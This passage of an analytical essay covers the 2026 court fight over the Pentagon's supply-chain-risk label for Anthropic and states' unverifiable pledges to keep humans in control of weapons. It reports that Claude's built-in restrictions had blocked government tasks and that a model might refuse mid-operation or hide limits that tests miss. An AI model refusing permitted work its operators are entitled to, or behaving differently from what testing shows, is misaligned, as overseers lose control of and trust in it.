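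The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing the supply of vital technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

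The majority didn't think Anthropic meant any harm, but held that its motives were irrelevant. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a criticism of the ruling by the technology trade association CCIA, the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a company that openly limits what its product will do creates a supply-chain risk.

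The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The Pentagon acted only when Amodei refused the contract term. The timing is good evidence for the majority's view, though it doesn't explain why Michael's memorandum included statements to the press as part of the risk.

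Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" in the 2018 law covers only subversive acts carried out by deception, because the law lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She argued that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

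The two courts disagree less about the law than one might expect from their rulings. The appeals majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of the 2010 law. The courts do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority thought it wanted to obtain a contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by the full appeals court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed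 rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

### Why Anthropic wanted more than a promise

The Pentagon's refusal to accept a clause against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance could suggest that it planned to use Claude for both, since the clause would otherwise have restricted little that it wanted to do. It may also have wanted to keep options that it didn't expect to use, and Amodei himself had said that autonomous weapons might become critical. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) suggests that the dispute could instead rest on how the two sides defined "autonomous" and "surveillance".

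Anthropic had reason to doubt that Parnell's assurance would last. Present officials can't bind their successors, and a promise to obey the law allows anything that later becomes legal. The Pentagon can itself rewrite some of the relevant rules, such as its policy on autonomous weapons. It offered compromise wording shortly before the deadline, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the wording came with "legalese" that would let officials disregard the safeguards at will.

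Even the clause that Anthropic wanted would have been hard to enforce. The company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and Lin describes its terms as "a purely contractual limit" that the company has no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic would learn of a breach only if an official, a contractor or a journalist revealed it. If the chance of that were one in twenty, the penalty would have to be more than twenty times what the Pentagon gained by the breach to deter it.

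If the Pentagon broke the clause, Anthropic's main penalty would have been to stop supplying Claude. But the Pentagon gave up Claude rather than accept the clause, so the prospect of losing it later might not have deterred officials much. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggested that the government might also try to stop Anthropic from withdrawing. Even as part of a contract, the clause would therefore have been close to an unenforced commitment. It could still have had some effect, because many officials routinely follow contracts, and a lawyer who read the clause might have stopped a project before it began.

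### Why the Pentagon doubted Anthropic

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that a model doesn't change after delivery to the Pentagon and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down.

The government then changed its argument and said that its real concern was new versions. Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the new model might contain restrictions that the old one lacked. The Pentagon could avoid this by keeping an old version, but would soon fall behind. The appeals majority accepted this concern, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

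The Pentagon and the companies that host Claude for it test each new version before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests wouldn't reveal a problem. A test reveals only the behaviour it provokes, so a model might still refuse an order that no tester had thought to give, but this is true of every supplier's models. Lin noted that many defence suppliers could also hide unwanted functions in an update.

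Anthropic differed from other suppliers mainly because it had strong views about military uses of its product and had given up money for them. It told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Anthropic refused the contract openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This is good evidence that it did not plan to sabotage the Pentagon's systems, because a company with that plan would have signed the contract to keep its access. By refusing, Anthropic acted like Gauthier's constrained maximizer, who won't give an assurance that she doesn't mean to keep.

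But the Pentagon could have believed everything Anthropic said about its values and still worried, because it could expect those values to shape the next version of Claude. Thayer (2026) argues similarly for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

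An Anthropic executive added to the Pentagon's doubts by questioning a contractor about its use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court link its concerns to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. According to Lin, nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

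Michael also says that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two prohibitions. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever wanted a role in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any restriction beyond its usage policies. If Michael's account is accurate, the offer of exceptions may have alarmed the Pentagon more than a flat prohibition would have, because a commander can plan around a fixed rule but can't know in advance whether a company will grant an exception during a battle.

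### Contracts, training, updates and statutes

Each means of binding the two sides depends on someone being able to notice a breach and do something about it:

| Means | Who could detect a breach | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term against a use | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic only if someone told it | Anthropic could sue or stop supplying Claude |
| Limit trained into the model | Whoever found a way round it | Nothing, unless someone reported it |
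| Promise not to add hidden limits to new versions | Testers, if their tests provoked the behaviour | The Pentagon could reject the version or exclude the supplier |
| Statute | Officials, congressional committees and courts, if they could see secret programmes | A court order, a loss of funding or a prosecution |

Of these limits, only one trained into the model can stop a forbidden act without someone else having to notice it first. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, whose principles include weighing helpfulness against harm, and has blocked it from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The commercial version also has separate safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Instead of these safeguards, the national-security version has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. When the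 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version in 2025, Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix this.

However, trained limits are poorly suited to Anthropic's two prohibitions. A model asked whether a photograph shows a tank can't determine whether an analyst or a missile will use the answer. An agency could divide the surveillance of one person into hundreds of harmless-looking questions. Whoever held the weights could also train the refusals away. Trained limits may still worry the Pentagon more than any other kind, because the model could refuse in the middle of an operation and nobody there could overrule it.

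A statute could meet both sides' main objections. If Congress banned warrantless purchases of Americans' data, or certain kinds of autonomous weapons, "all lawful uses" would exclude them, and no company would have to judge which uses are acceptable. Congress could later repeal the statute, but it would have to do so in public.

The effect of a statute also depends on the courts. Both supply-chain laws allow the secretary to exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, but this safeguard protected Anthropic in only one of the two courts. Under the 2010 law, Lin found "boilerplate" statements that no such measures were available but no sign that Hegseth had considered any. Under the 2018 law, the appeals majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

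### What OpenAI said about its own deal

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break on 27 February. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for the message's tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views. He added that OpenAI had since called its announcement of the deal confusing.

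A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt, quoting a partial transcript reviewed by CNBC, interprets this as leaving all operational decisions to Hegseth. Amodei had also written that military decisions belong to the government. A company could consistently hold both positions, because Altman was talking about particular operations, while Amodei wanted to exclude two kinds of use in advance. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

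If Henderson is right about the effect of the ruling, any AI company will find it harder to convince its staff and customers that it will keep its limits on military use. Staff and customers would have to believe that the company would accept exclusion from defence work rather than drop those limits.

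## States' pledges to keep humans in control of lethal force

Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and most countries want international limits on autonomy in conventional ones. These pledges are themselves unenforced commitments, like the retiring farmer's assurance. Each state can gain by accepting a limit that its rivals accept too, but it may later find that it could fight better without waiting for a human decision, and no inspector or court would stop it from breaking its word.

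### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States made its pledge in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain made one the same year in its policy on military AI. France joined them in a paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued the only statement on the subject that includes China. Russia has made no comparable pledge.

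| Who | Operative words | What they apply to |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | "a human 'in the loop'" | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
| Britain, 2022 | "human political control" | Its nuclear weapons, "at all times" |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement" | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons |
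| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The American and joint pledges cover both the information that reaches a leader and the decision, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A president who approved a launch within minutes because a computer had reported an attack would arguably comply with the Biden-Xi statement. So would a system like Perimeter, if officers in a bunker made the final decision. None of the four texts specifies how much the person in control must know or how long that person needs to think.

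These are probably the easiest promises of human control to keep. A leader who automates a launch gives up the most important decision they could face and risks a war caused by a faulty sensor. Most leaders wouldn't want to do that even without a pledge, so the pledge matters mainly for governments tempted to automate. Russia inherited Perimeter from the Soviet Union, so its silence is the most worrying gap in the table.

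### A directive that the Pentagon can rewrite

The main American rule on autonomy in conventional weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive bans no type of weapon, and the word "appropriate" lets the amount of judgement vary. With a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, it may consist of deciding when to switch the gun on.

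The Pentagon issued this directive to itself, so other countries have no right to complain if it breaks the rules. It can also change the rules without asking anyone, and is now doing so. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that orders the secretary of war to issue an updated directive. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and for clear lines of accountability. The deadline was 90 days, but the government had not published the new version by late September.

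The Pentagon is organising itself around autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials received deadlines for setting up the command two months after Hegseth proposed it. Setting it up doesn't break the directive, but the more the armed forces rely on autonomous weapons, the more they would give up by accepting a strict limit on them.

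### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that they can extend with protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. They adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in one of its committees to urge the parties to "advance to negotiations" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained. The United States had voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, under Biden. Its change of position illustrates the problem Patell and Guest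 raised about promises by a country that regularly changes its president.

On 5 September, experts from the 128 parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). American and Russian diplomats cut it heavily on the last day, according to Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua's summary of a Washington Post investigation. The two countries removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

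Several of the deleted requirements resemble rules in Directive 3000.09. The United States thus declined to promise other countries some of what it already required of its own forces. Its diplomats may have objected to the wording on technical grounds, but the deletions kept the American rules in a document that the Pentagon can revise alone. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the shortened text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

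The convention's review conference met in November to decide whether to start those negotiations. It ran past its last day into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed task shrank during the night. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies report the same outcome. The table also includes the experts' task as the parties set it in 2023, from a document of the United Nations (2025):

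| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| 2023 | "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument |
| 23 October 2026, a committee chair's proposal | Negotiate, with a draft protocol complete by 2028 |
| 21 November 2026, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 21 November 2026, by 3.30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

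Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The experts will now draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, which goes a little further than formulating elements of one, but states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

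The two powers' resistance suggests that they expect a binding text to constrain them. A government that expected to break a treaty without consequences would have had little reason to argue until half past three in the morning over one verb. If a project violated the treaty, the government's own military lawyers might stop it, allies might refuse to take part, and voters might object. Løvold cites a survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty, though the Future of Life Institute, which helped run it, is another campaigner. However, Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum and later invaded Ukraine, so its willingness to sign a treaty would not have proved much either.

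Britain has since proposed a broader promise. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and Russia, but it works by consensus, and its declarations are political statements that no court enforces.

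### What an inspector could see

Arms inspectors are used to counting weapons such as missiles, which are hard to hide and take time to build. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's missiles, bombers and bases.

A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack may look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference can be a software setting that a technician can change after the inspectors leave. Even an inspector who reads the whole program can't be sure that the drone will run it in battle, just as Rose couldn't be sure that Bill would run the code he had shown her. Governments also have good reason to refuse such inspections, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises its targets could learn how to fool it.

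An inspector watching the operators might find a person at every screen, but could not tell whether that person would study each target in wartime or trust the computer, as the Patriot crew did with the British Tornado. Wreckage from the battlefield, like that in Zaporizhzhia, may not show whether a person was in control either.

A ban on something visible would be easier to verify. States could agree, for example, not to build armed drones without a radio receiver. But a receiver would show only that a human could intervene, and a drone can be programmed to ignore it.

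### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a state gains G by secretly breaking its pledge. Other states detect the breach with probability d, and the state then loses L. If it keeps the gain whether or not anyone catches it, a straightforward maximizer keeps the pledge only if

G < d × L.

For example, a state might gain 3 units by letting its drones strike without an operator's approval. If other states find out, its allies stop sharing technology and its rivals remove human approval too, for a total loss of 12 units. The state keeps its pledge only if it thinks the chance of detection is above 3/12, or 25 per cent. If it expects inspectors to have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the change, it breaks the pledge, because the expected loss of 1.2 units is smaller than the gain.

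Repeated inspections help if each has a separate chance of catching the breach. Five inspections with a 10 per cent chance each would detect it 41 per cent of the time, because all five would miss it with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The expected loss would then be 4.9, more than the gain:

| Chance that one inspection detects the breach | Expected loss with one inspection | Expected loss with five | Does a gain of 3 still tempt the state? |
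|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 2.7 | Yes, in both cases |
| 10% | 1.2 | 4.9 | Only with one inspection |
| 30% | 3.6 | 10.0 | No |

The middle row overstates how well inspections would work for software. A state that restores the old program before every visit will fool all five teams in the same way, so later visits add almost nothing to the first. Results would come closer to the figures in the table if inspectors used different methods or arrived without warning.

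The size of L depends on what the state expects of its rivals. Suppose that 8 of the 12 comes from rivals abandoning human control in response. If the state believes that they have already done so secretly, it no longer has that 8 to lose. L falls to 4, and the chance of detection has to exceed 75 per cent for the state to keep its pledge. Suspicion alone can therefore lead states to break a pledge that would otherwise have held, even when every state would have preferred to keep it.

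### Ways to raise the chance of detection

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways to check how states develop and use large AI systems. One relies on security features inside the AI chips and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, through channels such as whistleblower programmes. Unlike repeated software inspections, the six approaches are largely independent of one another. If each had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a breach, the six together would have a 47 per cent chance, enough in the example to make cheating unprofitable. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or needs much more testing.

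Their methods are meant for computing that uses thousands of advanced chips. They could help to enforce a limit on training large military models, or on running a targeting system from a data centre. They would be much less useful for checking what a single drone does with its small onboard computer. The exception is whistleblowing, because somebody has to install the forbidden software and could report it, though few people in an authoritarian state would take that risk.

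An older proposal, made by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann in 2013, fits drones better. States would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and decided, and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of it with a treaty organisation. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the attack, but a record altered later would no longer match it. If investigators questioned a strike, the state would have to produce the original record. This avoids the problem of software being changed after an inspection, because it checks the attack itself. It can't prove that the operator thought carefully, or reveal a fleet of autonomous drones that a state is saving for its next war.

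The 2026 proposals are less specific about weapons. The Manchester Compact's independent checks and Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantees would both apply to AI in general. For now, a state considering a pledge on autonomous weapons should probably assume that d is low.

### Keeping the pledge without a penalty

If nobody can detect a breach, or nobody would respond to one, d × L is zero. A straightforward maximizer then keeps its pledge only if breaking it brings no gain. A government whose submarines can survive any attack may well gain nothing by breaking a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Breaking such a pledge for drones is more likely to bring a gain. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can finish an attack alone is more useful than one that drifts off course when it loses its link.

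When a state would gain by breaking its pledge, only its own disposition to keep its word can make it comply. With the payoffs from the caps, a constrained maximizer would keep the pledge only if she thought her rival was more likely than not to be keeping its word. That condition is hard to meet when the rival's compliance depends on software she can't see.

She needs less confidence in her rival if being cheated would hurt her less. Suppose she could detect the other side's autonomous drones in the first days of a war and switch her own to autonomous mode, so that being cheated left her with 1/4 instead of 0. To make keeping her own pledge worthwhile, she would then need only a 20 per cent chance that the rival was keeping its pledge, since 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/4 equals the 1/3 she would get if both sides abandoned it. But she has to write and test the software for this in peacetime. Her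 rival will probably learn of it and may reasonably wonder whether it is switched off.

### A ban that has lasted

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a treaty banning autonomous weapons would be unworkable. They expected autonomy to arrive gradually, in systems much like their predecessors, so states would disagree about what the ban covered. The least scrupulous states would also be the least likely to comply. They preferred national rules and shared standards based on the existing laws of war, which is close to the current American position.

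Human Rights Watch answered such doubts in 2015 by pointing to blinding lasers. In October 1995 the parties to the same convention adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Such weapons were close to use, as a Chinese company had offered one for sale that year. The US Army was also developing a portable laser that could damage eyes, but the Pentagon then cancelled it. The protocol provides for no inspections, yet there is no record of any army adopting blinding lasers as a regular weapon in the three decades since.

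This is strong evidence against the view that states will always break a ban that nobody can verify. Compliance with the laser ban is also hard to check, because the ban allows lasers that measure distances or temporarily dazzle people, and a dazzling laser can blind at higher power or shorter range. States also reached agreement under a consensus rule, which meant that the United States, Russia and China all had to accept the text.

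Governments accepted the protocol at least partly because they were giving up little. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him, and governments feared having to care for thousands of their own blinded veterans. In the formula, G was small, so even a slight risk of disgrace could outweigh it. The protocol also came before armies had built units and tactics around the weapon. Autonomous drones offer their owners far more than blinding lasers did, and the Pentagon is already creating a command for them.

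The ban on blinding lasers is therefore a better precedent for the nuclear pledges than for a general ban on autonomous weapons. Few governments would gain from letting a machine launch nuclear missiles, and the idea would horrify the public at least as much as blinding lasers did. A formal agreement that covered only nuclear launch and included Russia might last without inspectors for the same reasons the laser ban did. For conventional weapons, Anderson and Waxman's prediction looks more plausible while the war in Ukraine keeps showing what drones can do after they lose contact with their operators.
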